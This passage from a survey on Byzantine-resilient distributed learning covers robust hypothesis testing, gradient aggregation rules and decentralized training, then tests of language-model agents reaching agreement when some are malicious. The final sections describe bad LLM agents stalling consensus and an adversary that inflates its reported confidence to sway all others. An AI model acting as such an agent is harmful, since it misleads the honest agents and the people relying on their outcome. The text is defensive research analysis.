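So far the agents have averaged fixed starting values, and any outcome in the honest range was acceptable. In many problems, though, there is a true answer, and evidence about it keeps arriving. Suppose one of three pumps, A, B or C, is leaking. One agent's sensor reacts only to a leak in pump A, and another's reacts only to a leak in pump B. Neither agent can always identify the leaking pump alone, but together they can.

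Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, study this problem with m possible hypotheses, of which one is true. Each agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each hypothesis. In every round it receives a new private signal and its neighbours' beliefs. Without bad agents, agent i's new belief in hypothesis θ is

$$\mu^i_t(\theta) \;\propto\; \ell_i(s^i_{1,t}\mid\theta)\,\prod_j \mu^j_{t-1}(\theta)^{a_{ij}}$$

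Here $\ell_i(s^i_{1,t}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of all the signals that agent i has seen up to round t if θ is true, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. The product is a geometric average of beliefs, so taking logarithms turns it into linear averaging. It has the same weakness as linear averaging, because a bad agent that keeps sending a tiny probability for the true hypothesis can drag down everyone's belief in that hypothesis.

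Beliefs are harder to filter than single numbers because each belief is a list of numbers. If three honest agents hold the beliefs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then every entry of (0, 0, 0) is within the honest range, but (0, 0, 0) is not a belief because its entries don't sum to 1. Su and Vaidya use a theorem by Tverberg instead of filtering each entry separately. By this theorem, any (m + 1)f + 1 points in m dimensions can be split into f + 1 parts whose convex hulls share a point. With at most f bad agents, at least one part contains only honest beliefs, so the shared point lies in their convex hull. For single numbers and f = 1, the shared point is the median of the three numbers.

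An agent has to find such a point for every subset of that size among the messages it holds. With three hypotheses, two bad agents and twenty messages, there are 167,960 subsets of nine in every round. Su and Vaidya therefore propose a second rule that compares two hypotheses at a time. Agents can then filter single numbers, and the work per round grows only as m²n log n. The second rule also requires less of the agents' combined evidence, and this requirement doesn't grow with the number of hypotheses.

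For their first rule, they require a network on which the honest agents would reach consensus whatever their starting values. Vyavahare, Su and Vaidya (2019), in *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Agents Under Relaxed Network Condition*, show that this is unnecessary. They consider every network that could remain after deleting the bad agents and up to mf further incoming links per honest agent, to allow for the filtering. In each of these networks there are one or more groups whose members can all reach one another and hear nobody outside. Every other agent hears from at least one such group, directly or through others. Their condition is that for each such group P, and each false hypothesis θ,

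$$\sum_{j\in P} D\big(\ell_j(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\,\|\,\ell_j(\cdot\mid\theta)\big) \neq 0$$

where θ* is the true hypothesis. The divergence D is zero only if agent j's signals have the same distribution under both hypotheses. The sum is therefore non-zero if at least one member can tell θ from the truth. Under this condition, every honest agent's belief converges to the true hypothesis with probability 1.

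If filtering cuts the two groups of four off from each other, averaging leaves one at 10 and the other at 20 forever. But if each group has an honest agent watching pump A and another watching pump B, both groups will find the leak and therefore agree. The network needs fewer links between groups, but each group that filtering might cut off needs its own evidence. Vyavahare and colleagues prove that their condition is sufficient but leave open whether it is necessary.

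### A test with drones

In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Hypothesis Testing With Time-Varying Network Topology*, Wu, Carr and colleagues (2020) simulated drones that had to work out which of their team were compromised. Each hypothesis is a possible set of compromised drones, so a team of twelve has 2¹² = 4,096 hypotheses. The drones could see and communicate only at short range, and a compromised drone flew a different route from the one assigned to it.

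Each drone keeps a local belief based only on what it has seen, and a second belief that it shares. To update its shared belief in a hypothesis, it first needs messages from at least 2f + 1 drones that can tell this hypothesis from each alternative. It drops the f lowest beliefs it received and takes the minimum of the rest and its own local belief. Finally, it rescales its beliefs so that they add up to one.

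Dropping the lowest beliefs prevents bad drones from ruling out the true hypothesis by reporting zero belief in it. The highest beliefs can stay because the rule takes the minimum of what remains, and a high report can't raise that minimum above an honest drone's belief. Of the 2f + 1 informed drones, at most f are bad and the filter removes at most f, so at least one honest and informed drone remains. Its belief in a false hypothesis tends to zero, so the minimum does too.

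In a test with five drones, one of them bad, the good drones settled on the truth at about step 16 when they needed all the messages at once, and at step 9 when they could collect messages over several steps. A larger test used the second method with ten good drones and two bad ones that always sent the same false hypothesis. Wu and colleagues report that the good drones' average shared belief reached the truth significantly faster than their average local belief.

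Encouragingly, sharing made the good drones faster despite false messages from the two bad drones. But the local beliefs were converging on the truth too, so the test doesn't show that a team can find an answer its members could not have found separately. The bad drones also repeated one fixed message, although the theory allows them to adapt to everything the others do.

### Choosing new neighbours

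Under the averaging rules above, an agent can't change its neighbours. In *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents replace them. Each agent sends its new value and the values it used to calculate the new one. Its neighbours repeat the calculation, and if the result doesn't match, they announce that the sender is bad. The honest agents then cut their links to the sender and pick new neighbours from a larger network of permitted links.

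Only this larger network has to be robust, and (F + 1)-robustness is enough, compared with the (2F + 1)-robustness that guarantees success for W-MSR. After each honest agent has removed up to F bad neighbours, the permitted links still connect all the honest agents. With the bad agents gone, there are no extreme values to filter, so an agent needs only one neighbour.

In a simulation with ten agents and F = 2, two agents turned bad at step 120, and cutting them off also separated two honest agents from the rest. The honest agents then formed new links, chosen from a permitted set that was 3-robust, and reached agreement. They failed to converge when they used W-MSR on the original links, even before the attack began. However, the original network was only 1-robust, so W-MSR had no guarantee there, and the new method could use links that W-MSR was not allowed to use.

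The weaker requirement on the network depends on stronger assumptions about detection. Gao and colleagues assume that the check exposes every bad agent, that announcements about who is bad are reliable and that no attack happens at the start. W-MSR needs none of these assumptions, and its guarantee also covers an agent that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule. Recalculation also works only if neighbours can repeat an agent's update exactly, which they can't do if the agent samples its data or words at random and doesn't share those random choices.

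## How many corrupted participants can joint training withstand?

Agents that average their values after filtering out extreme ones end up somewhere in the range of the honest agents' values, and often any value in that range is acceptable. Joint training is more demanding because the server needs a vector close to the average of the honest gradients in every round, and small errors can add up over thousands of rounds.

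In each round of distributed gradient descent, worker i sends the server a gradient $g_i$, and the server updates the parameters $x_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,A(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

where A is the aggregation rule and η is a small step size. Suppose the model has one parameter and five workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50. The four honest gradients average 1.0, but the mean of all five is −9.2, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction and about nine times too far. The bad worker can also aim. If it knows that the honest gradients add up to 4, it can make the mean equal any number v by sending 5v − 4.

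Giving workers different weights doesn't help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no rule based on a linear combination of the gradients tolerates even one bad worker. A bad worker with a weight of 1% can offset that low weight by sending a vector a hundred times larger.

### Rules that limit one worker's influence

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both handle each parameter separately. The first takes the median of the n values the server receives for that parameter. The second drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. The trimmed mean is close to the W-MSR filter, except that the server has no value of its own to compare with, so it always drops f values from each end.

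Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole gradients. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s_i = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{closest}(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The server then uses only the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each gradient's score depends on its two closest neighbours. The two gradients of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 1.1 and 0.9 each score 0.02, and −50 scores about 5,192. Krum therefore outputs 1.0.

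Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). Each gradient's score then covers at least f + 1 neighbours. At most f − 1 of a bad gradient's neighbours can also be bad, so it can't get a low score unless it is close to some honest gradients.

| Rule | Output in the example | Requirement | Bad workers tolerated out of ten |
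|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | no bad workers | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Krum | 1.0 | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 3 |

The median has a practical advantage over trimming because the server doesn't have to choose f. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out that, to trim correctly, the server must know how many workers are bad.

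Krum uses only one gradient per round, which wastes the work of the other honest participants. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients, and practitioners often prefer it because it performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's. A slightly different version of MultiKrum, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), tolerates any number of corrupted participants f < n/2, where n is the total number of participants.

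Krum can also fail when errors are spread across workers. Suppose a model has five parameters and five workers each send a gradient with one wrong entry, each in a different position. Krum picks one of these gradients, so its output is wrong. The coordinate-wise median still works because four of the five entries in each position are right. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that every rule that outputs one of its inputs has this weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that describe data as a blend of subpopulations in *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (2026). Their method needs most machines to be right about each subpopulation, but only one machine has to be right about all of them.

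### Why a bad half defeats every rule

If four of ten workers are bad, the median of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values, because the six honest values can't all be on the same side of it. If five are bad, no rule for combining the values is safe. Suppose five workers send 1 and the other five send 101. The server should use 1 if the first five are honest and 101 if the others are. It receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its answer is at least 50 away from the correct one in one of them. The bad workers can make this error as large as they like by sending a value further from the honest one.

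The limit here is a half rather than a third because a worker that reports to one server can't equivocate.

The argument assumes that the server is honest and sees only the gradients. It doesn't apply if the server has other evidence about which machines are bad, or its own data for testing what each worker sends.

### When honest gradients differ

Even a small share of bad workers can do lasting damage if the honest workers have different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, describes a case in which every worker is honest and their data alternate between −1 and +1. With 21 workers, eleven have −1 and ten have +1, so the mean is about −0.05. Both Krum and the median output −1.

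An attacker can make this worse without sending anything unusual. In the "mimic" attack, all the bad workers copy one honest worker, so the server counts that worker's data several times. The server can't filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The table shows the percentage of test images that the trained model classified correctly. It includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

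| Rule | 20 workers, none bad, different data | 25 workers, 5 mimics, similar data | 25 workers, 5 mimics, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |

The plain mean did best in all three tests, although a single worker sending −50 could have ruined it. A robust rule can therefore do worse than the plain mean, and how much worse depends on how different the honest workers' data are.

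Some error is unavoidable under any rule. Suppose eight workers send a gradient of 0 and two send 4. If the two that sent 4 are bad, the honest mean is 0. But those two might be honest workers with unusual data, and two of the workers that sent 0 might be bad. The honest gradients would then be six 0s and two 4s, with a mean of 1. The server can't tell these cases apart, so its best answer is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 in both.

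In the second case, the honest spread G² (the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean) is 3, so the squared error is G²/12. The same calculation for any bad share δ below a half shows that no rule can guarantee a squared error below

$$\frac{\delta}{4(1-2\delta)}\,G^2$$

For small δ, this grows in proportion to both δ and the spread among honest participants. It grows without limit as δ approaches a half, so the failure at a half is the extreme case of the same ambiguity.

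Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for training as a whole. Training stalls once the honest participants' mean gradient is about as small as the server's error in estimating it, so the model may never reach the exact optimum.

Karimireddy and colleagues also show how to get close to the bound. The server shuffles the gradients, groups them into buckets of s gradients, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s. With buckets of a suitable size, the squared error is at most a constant times δ times the honest spread. This holds for a bad share of up to a quarter with Krum and up to a half with the geometric median. The error bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters, because small errors in many coordinates add up. An error of 0.01 in each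 of a million parameters, for example, amounts to a distance of 10. But they suspect that this bound is too pessimistic, because the coordinate-wise median often did better than Krum in practice.

Bucketing can also increase the share of bad inputs. If three of ten workers are bad and the server forms five pairs, the bad workers may land in three different pairs and spoil 60% of the averages. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle may leave the spread among honest inputs as large as before, and that such rounds give bad workers their best opportunity. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, avoids shuffling by replacing each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself.

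In the first section's example, the honest gradients were 1, 1, 1 and 5, and a bad worker also sent 5. The median was 1, although the honest mean was 2. With f = 1, mixing turns each 1 into 2 and each 5 into 3, so the median becomes 2. But if the bad worker sends 1 instead, the mixed values are four 1s and a 2, and the median is 1 again. No rule can remove the ambiguity about which gradients are honest. Still, mixing consistently gave a smaller error than bucketing in experiments by Allouah and colleagues.

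### When the remaining error disappears

If the error depends on how much the honest workers' gradients differ, it can vanish when those gradients agree. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach the exact optimum if the honest workers differ only mildly or if the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit all their data at once. When the parameters fit everyone's data, every honest gradient is zero, so the gradients agree.

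For example, suppose one honest worker's error is (x − 3)² and another's is 2(x − 3)². At x = 13 their gradients are 20 and 40, but at x = 3.01 they are 0.02 and 0.04. A bad worker must shrink its gradient too to pass for an honest one, so it loses influence as training approaches the optimum.

This requires the evidence to be spread across enough honest workers. If only two of ten honest workers have nonzero gradients, the server may treat them as attackers and stop, even though other parameters would fit everyone's data.

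Su and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, work out how many honest agents can influence the outcome. They study networks without a server in which each agent has a cost that depends on one number, x, and the agents look for the x that minimises a weighted average of the honest agents' costs. A bad agent can claim that its cost is ½(x − 100)², and the others can't rule this out. If a network with h honest agents is designed to tolerate f bad ones, no procedure can guarantee a non-zero weight to more than h − f of the honest agents. With ten agents, three of them bad, and f = 3, the limit is four of the seven honest agents. If all ten are honest and f is still 3, the limit is seven.

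On a complete network, the algorithm guarantees that four honest agents each get a weight of at least one eighth. Whether that is enough depends on how redundant the agents' information is. Suppose three honest agents want to locate a point (u, v), and they measure u, v and u + v, one each. Any two of these measurements determine the point, so a procedure that gives weight to at least two of the agents finds it exactly.

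### Attacks hidden in the noise

Random sampling makes honest gradients vary even when all the workers draw data from the same source. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A bad worker that always sends 0 looks ordinary in any one round, but its error is in the same direction every time, while honest noise averages out over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues report that such attacks break most earlier robust rules and eventually make training diverge.

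One defence is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient, each worker sends a running average:

$$m_i^{t} = (1-\alpha)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,g_i^{t}$$

With α = 0.1 and independent noise, the standard deviation of what honest workers send eventually falls from 1 to about 0.23. A vector of 0 is then more than four standard deviations from the honest mean, so a robust rule is much more likely to limit its effect. The server could also add up each worker's deviations over many rounds. Momentum doesn't help with heterogeneity, because an honest worker with unusual data deviates in the same direction every round, just as the attacker does.

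Karimireddy and colleagues also study centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, which can be its result from the previous round, and computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

This is a mean in which no worker can pull the result away from v by more than τ/n. With v = 1, τ = 0.5 and the five gradients from the start of this section, the pull of −50 counts as only −0.5, and the result is 0.9. If the workers keep sending the same gradients and the server uses each result as its next guess, the next results are 0.88 and 0.876, and they settle at 0.875, where the honest workers' total upward pull equals the bad worker's limited downward pull of 0.5.

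Clipping doesn't discard unusual gradients, which helps when honest participants have different data. In the mimic test with such data, it reached 91.5%, far above the medians and Krum and close to the plain mean's 92.7%.

### Training without a server

A server is a single point of failure, and all the guarantees for central training assume that it is honest. Without a server, each agent keeps its own copy of the parameters, and the agents must agree on the parameters as well as learn them.

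In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) prove that this problem is equivalent to one they call averaging agreement. Each honest agent starts with a vector, and Δ is the largest distance between any two of these vectors. The agents must bring their vectors as close together as required without moving the average of the honest vectors by more than CΔ, where C is a constant that depends on the procedure. Unlike the approximate agreement of the previous section, averaging agreement allows the agents to finish slightly outside the honest range.

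Agents that have a procedure for averaging agreement can use it to train. In each round, they do the following:

1. Each agent computes a gradient at its own parameters.
2. The agents run averaging agreement on the gradients.
3. Each agent uses the result to update its parameters.
4. The agents run averaging agreement on the parameters, so that their copies don't drift apart.

Let K be the largest difference between two honest agents' true gradients at the same parameters. Training can reduce the honest agents' average gradient to about CK or less. If all the honest data come from the same source, K is zero, and a simpler version of the method can make this gradient as small as required.

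Conversely, agents with a joint training procedure can use it to average their starting vectors $x_i$. Each agent defines its error as $\lVert\theta - x_i\rVert^2$. The average error is smallest at the mean of the starting vectors, so training moves the agents towards that mean. Any limit on averaging agreement therefore also limits joint training, however the agents learn.

In an asynchronous network of n agents, f of them corrupted, averaging agreement is impossible if n ≤ 3f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues achieve it whenever n ≥ 3f + 1 by combining a trimmed mean with a broadcast protocol that prevents an agent from sending different vectors to different recipients. They also give an algorithm that keeps the honest average closer to its starting point but requires n ≥ 6f + 1. Each agent discards f of the vectors it has received so that the remaining ones are as close together as possible, then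 averages those. With nineteen agents, the trimmed mean tolerates six corrupted agents and this algorithm tolerates three.

Even with enough honest agents, the result may be inaccurate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with h honest agents and f bad ones, C is at least f/h in a synchronous network and at least 2f/h in an asynchronous one. With seven honest agents and three bad ones, these lower bounds are 3/7 and 6/7. The bound doubles when messages can arrive late because an agent that waits for only h messages may receive f from bad agents and miss f from honest ones.

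They also state that the trimmed-mean method needs only n ≥ 2f + 1 in a synchronous network. That can hold only if something prevents equivocation, such as signatures or a broadcast that every agent hears. Otherwise, one bad agent could prevent two honest agents from agreeing, as in the previous section.

In tests with ten machines and large image models, the smallest-diameter algorithm was up to 1.7 times slower than unprotected training when data was assumed to be similar across machines, and up to 4.8 times slower without that assumption. The trimmed mean was about 22 to 24 times slower in the first case and 46 to 51 times slower in the second. These tests measured how much protection slows training, not how well it withstands an attack.

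### Training over a sparse network

In gossip training, agents communicate only with their neighbours and repeatedly move their parameters towards their neighbours' parameters. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) shows how many corrupted neighbours such agents can withstand. In its method, each agent applies a robust rule to the differences between its own parameters and those of its neighbours, then changes its parameters by a fraction of the result.

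Two properties of the network matter. One is b, the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to its bad neighbours. The other is the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest agents' network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. The connectivity μ is zero if the honest agents are split into separate groups, and it is small if only a few links join the groups. Gaucher and colleagues prove that one step brings honest agents closer, on average, to their original mean if

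$$2\rho b < \mu$$

where ρ measures the quality of the aggregation rule, with smaller values being better. They also prove that no method can give a guarantee once the weight of bad neighbours passes a certain threshold, and that some rules reach this threshold.

If every agent is linked to every other with a weight of 1, then b = f and μ = n − f. With ρ = 1, the condition becomes 2f < n − f, which is the usual requirement that fewer than a third of the agents are bad. A practical rule in the same paper has ρ = 2, so the condition guarantees success only when fewer than a fifth are bad.

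The condition is also consistent with the result for the network in the previous section where two groups of four got stuck at 10 and 20. Each agent there had two links to the other group, and μ is 4. With ρ = 1, the condition therefore allows each honest agent one additional bad neighbour but not two, and filtering with F = 2 is what left the groups unable to agree. Unlike robustness, μ is easy to calculate for a known network, but here it refers to the honest part of the network, and nobody knows which agents are honest. μ may stay high if the bad agents are spread out at random, but an attacker who can choose which agents to corrupt may leave only weak links between the honest ones.

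On a sparse network, a single step rarely brings the agents' parameters close enough together. Repeating the step brings them closer, but the bias that bad agents add each time accumulates. The agents may end up in close agreement but further from the honest mean than they were after one step.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) combines momentum and clipping for such networks. Each agent ignores the neighbours whose parameters are furthest from its own, up to the largest total weight that bad neighbours could have, and clips the rest around its own parameters. Training then reduces the square of the honest agents' average gradient to at most of the order of δG²/γ², where δ is the weight of bad neighbours and γ, the spectral gap, measures how quickly information spreads among honest agents. This bound is a hundred times larger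 when γ is 0.1 than when it is 1, so a sparse network can magnify the error caused by heterogeneity. The proof also requires δ to be small compared with γ².

### Agents that act on what they learn

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. Agents that face the same arms can learn faster by sharing results, but a bad agent can report that a good arm is poor.

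Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, assume that at most a known share α of each honest agent's neighbours is bad, with α below a half. The agents work in long periods and share their results only at the end of each one. For each arm, an agent sets aside reports based on too few trials, drops the highest and lowest of the remaining averages, and takes the mean of the rest. The main part of its regret over T rounds is then at most of the order of

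$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\sum_k \frac{\ln^2 T}{v_i\,\Delta_k}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the difference in average reward between arm k and the best arm, the sum covers every arm that is worse than the best, and $v_i$ is the size of the smallest neighbourhood among agent i and its neighbours. Cooperation still divides the regret by roughly the number of neighbours, while bad agents multiply it by 1/(1 − 2α). This factor is 2.5 if 30% of the neighbours are bad and 10 if 45% are.

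The method works even when almost half the agents in each neighbourhood are bad and can send different messages to different neighbours. This is possible because each agent only has to estimate the arms' rewards, not reach agreement with the others. The rewards are the same for everyone, so honest reports differ only by chance.

Agents can also ignore everyone else, which makes them immune to false reports. Hu and colleagues tested their method on a small network with two bad agents, where no honest agent had more than one bad neighbour. Their method did better than the other cooperative method, but only about as well as an algorithm in which agents never communicate. They suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to help and expect a larger advantage in bigger networks, which they haven't yet demonstrated.

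Reinforcement learning is harder because actions also change the situation the agents face next. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) studies a version in which each agent receives a private reward and the agents try to maximise the average of all their rewards. They share and average the parameters they use to estimate future rewards. The paper cites earlier work showing that agents generally can't learn optimal policies if some of them are Byzantine, and notes that existing methods only bring the parameters near the values they would reach without an attack.

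Their own method reaches exactly those values, but under a weaker threat. They assume that every agent is honest and that an attacker can alter or drop at most F messages in the whole network at each time step. Agents relay the messages they receive, so an agent may receive several copies of the same message by different routes. It accepts a message only if at least r − F copies match, where r is greater than 2F. With F = 1 and r = 3, an agent with three routes to another gets at least two true copies and at most one false copy.

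The method requires that the pairs of agents with at least r routes of one or two links between them together connect the whole network, and that every other pair have at most r − 2F − 1 such routes. This condition is quick to check. Many earlier methods instead require (2F + 1)-robustness, and Lee and Panagou cite a proof that checking it is coNP-complete, so an efficient test for every network probably doesn't exist. Their convergence proof covers only linear estimates of future rewards, although they also try the method with nonlinear estimates on robots that have to move in formation.

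Comparing copies reveals when a message was altered in transit, because the altered copy no longer matches the original. It does not protect against a bad agent that sends false parameters or misreports its private reward, because every copy of the false message would match.

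## Do language-model agents agree when some of them are faulty?

In the networks covered so far, a designer writes the rule for combining messages and the agents run it as code. A language-model agent usually gets a prompt instead. It reads what the others wrote and produces its next message, and there is no theorem for predicting that message. Researchers have tested such agents on two kinds of task. In one, the agents must all agree on a number, and any number will do. In the other, they answer questions that have a correct answer.

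### Agreeing on an arbitrary number

Berdoz and colleagues used the number task, with agents built on the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. A run ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or timed out after 50 rounds. It succeeded if the honest agents then all held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

No agent benefited from the group choosing one number over another. In runs without bad agents, the group could have solved the task at once with a rule such as "adopt the lowest number anyone proposed in the first round". Yet the larger model succeeded in only 67.4% of these runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, for the overall rate of 41.6% mentioned in the first section. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

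The wording of the prompt mattered too. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs when its prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, and in 75.4% when it didn't. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as not mentioning malicious agents, but the version they print tells the agents that everyone is honest and that they should trust each other. The 16-point difference is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might have given a result anywhere in between.

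They then put one to four bad agents beside eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Valid agreement became even rarer, and they report that a single bad agent was enough to cause a collapse. The bad agents mainly prevented a decision, since most failures were timeouts. Few runs stopped with the honest agents on different numbers or on a number that none of them had started with.

Each setting has only 25 runs, so a setting with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to 13%. The total number of runs is also unclear, because twelve settings without bad agents at 25 runs each make 300, but the paper gives 600.

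### How much of the stalling comes from the rules?

The stopping rule counts the votes of all agents, including the bad ones. If the bad agents never vote to stop, the honest agents alone have to supply two thirds of the total.

| Bad agents | All agents | Votes needed | Honest agents who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four bad agents, if none of them votes to stop, one honest agent that hesitates to do so is enough to cause a timeout, even when all eight honest agents hold the same number. Such a run goes into the same category as one in which their numbers are scattered. The bad agents' instructions did let them vote to stop once the honest agents had agreed anyway, and some may have done so.

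The honest agents had reasons to hesitate. Under one rule in the prompt for making proposals, ALL agents must propose the same value to win, which a bad agent can prevent forever. Later, the same prompt requires only the honest agents to match. A separate prompt for voting gives the correct rule and adds that malicious agents may never agree. However, each agent writes private notes when it makes a proposal and reads them when it votes, so the wrong rule could carry over. To vote correctly, an agent also has to guess which of the others are honest. It must also judge whether the shared number was an agent's starting value, although the summary it receives lists only the previous round's proposals.

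These rules can't explain all of the failures. More than half of the runs without bad agents also failed, even though a group of eight needed only six votes in those runs. In some of the example runs that Berdoz and colleagues plot, the proposals also failed to converge. To separate the two causes, one would have to record whether the honest agents' numbers matched when time ran out.

The experiment also differs from the theorems on exact agreement in that it tests whether prompted models find a working procedure by themselves. A designer who only needs agreement could have each model state a number once, then use ordinary code to run a classical agreement procedure on those numbers. With eight honest agents and up to three bad ones, that procedure would succeed every time, because the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 holds.

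### Filtering the numbers before the model reads them

Anand and Pappas took a step in that direction. Their agents ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, for a fixed number of rounds with no vote on stopping. Code deleted the f lowest and f highest proposals before each honest agent read the rest. As the section on exact agreement described, the agents often failed to agree without this filter and almost always agreed with it. The failures without the filter also show that language-model agents can stall even when they don't vote on stopping.

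More rounds didn't help the unfiltered agents. With six faulty agents, they failed in all ten runs whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

In practice nobody knows how many agents are bad, so Anand and Pappas also set f to 6 when there were none, two or four. Agents with the filter agreed in every run, while those without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The result with no bad agents is the most informative, because there was nothing harmful to remove. The filter discarded twelve of the proposals each of the fifteen agents received, leaving only two or three from the middle. Since every agent received proposals from all the others, they all read nearly the same two or three numbers. The filter had therefore produced most of the agreement already, and the models only had to settle the remaining differences.

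The filter helped much less on a sparser network. Anand and Pappas checked by computer that this network met the classical condition for up to four bad agents. Up to that number, unfiltered agents mostly agreed. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's dense links, but unfiltered agents often failed to agree on complete networks, which are denser still. Chance may explain some of the difference. In their tests on complete networks with two bad agents and a temperature of 0.5, the success rate of unfiltered agents ranged from 10% to 70%, with each figure based on ten runs.

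All of these models are small, and larger ones may well do better. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested seven models in a game whose players prefer different outcomes. The open models agreed only if they could message everyone or if a majority favoured one option from the start. ChatGPT 5.6-sol also agreed when it could message only its neighbours, partly because its messages included more about what its other neighbours were doing. Without messages, it could still agree by following the majority it saw, except in a network of tight clusters with few links between them, where it never agreed. Following a local majority has the same weakness there as averaging with a filter, because agents mostly see others in their own cluster. The weak results for small models may therefore be out of date, but none of these players was trying to prevent agreement,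 so there is no comparable figure for strong models facing an adversary.

### Following the most confident agent

When a question has a correct answer, an agent can work on it alone and compare its result with the others' answers. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this approach in a method called confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). They report that it works with six bad agents out of seven (85.7%), which seems to contradict the one-third limit.

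Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network then decides in two steps:

1. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour whose confidence is higher than its own.
2. The network chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The confidence can come from the agent's own reply or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained the probe on answers they had marked right or wrong, and it was correct about 85% of the time on new mathematics answers.

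The agents treated as faulty in these tests were weaker models that followed the procedure and reported their confidence honestly. Six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo worked with one GPT-4o-mini, or six copies of Llama 3 with one Llama 3.1. In one mathematics test, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were right. Even if the strong agent was always right, the six supposedly Byzantine agents must have been right 65% of the time.

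Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per subject, chosen so that the strong model would do well and the weak one badly. In the tests with the probe, exactly one of the seven agents was right at the start. Afterwards, all seven were right on a complete network, three on a chain, and two on a star with a weak agent at its centre. In each case, the agents that were right were the strong agent and its direct neighbours. The tests therefore measure, in effect, whether the strong model had the highest confidence on ten questions. Stated confidence was less reliable than the probe. On questions about what is safe to answer, using it raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 30.0% on a complete network and lowered it from 20.0% to 8.6% on a tree.

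This is consistent with the one-third limit, which applies when agents combine private values that nobody else can check and faulty agents may do anything. If the task is instead to factorise 8,633, one agent that answers 89 × 97 can convince all the others, however many disagree, because they can check the answer by multiplying. The method uses confidence in place of such a check. This works as long as confident agents tend to be right, and the method then doesn't need to count agents.

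But an adversarial agent can report any confidence. If six agents answer 12 with a confidence of 0.9 and an adversary answers 15 with a confidence of 1, all six switch to 15. A method that worked despite six weak models can therefore fail when there is one adversary.

### Scoring the answers independently

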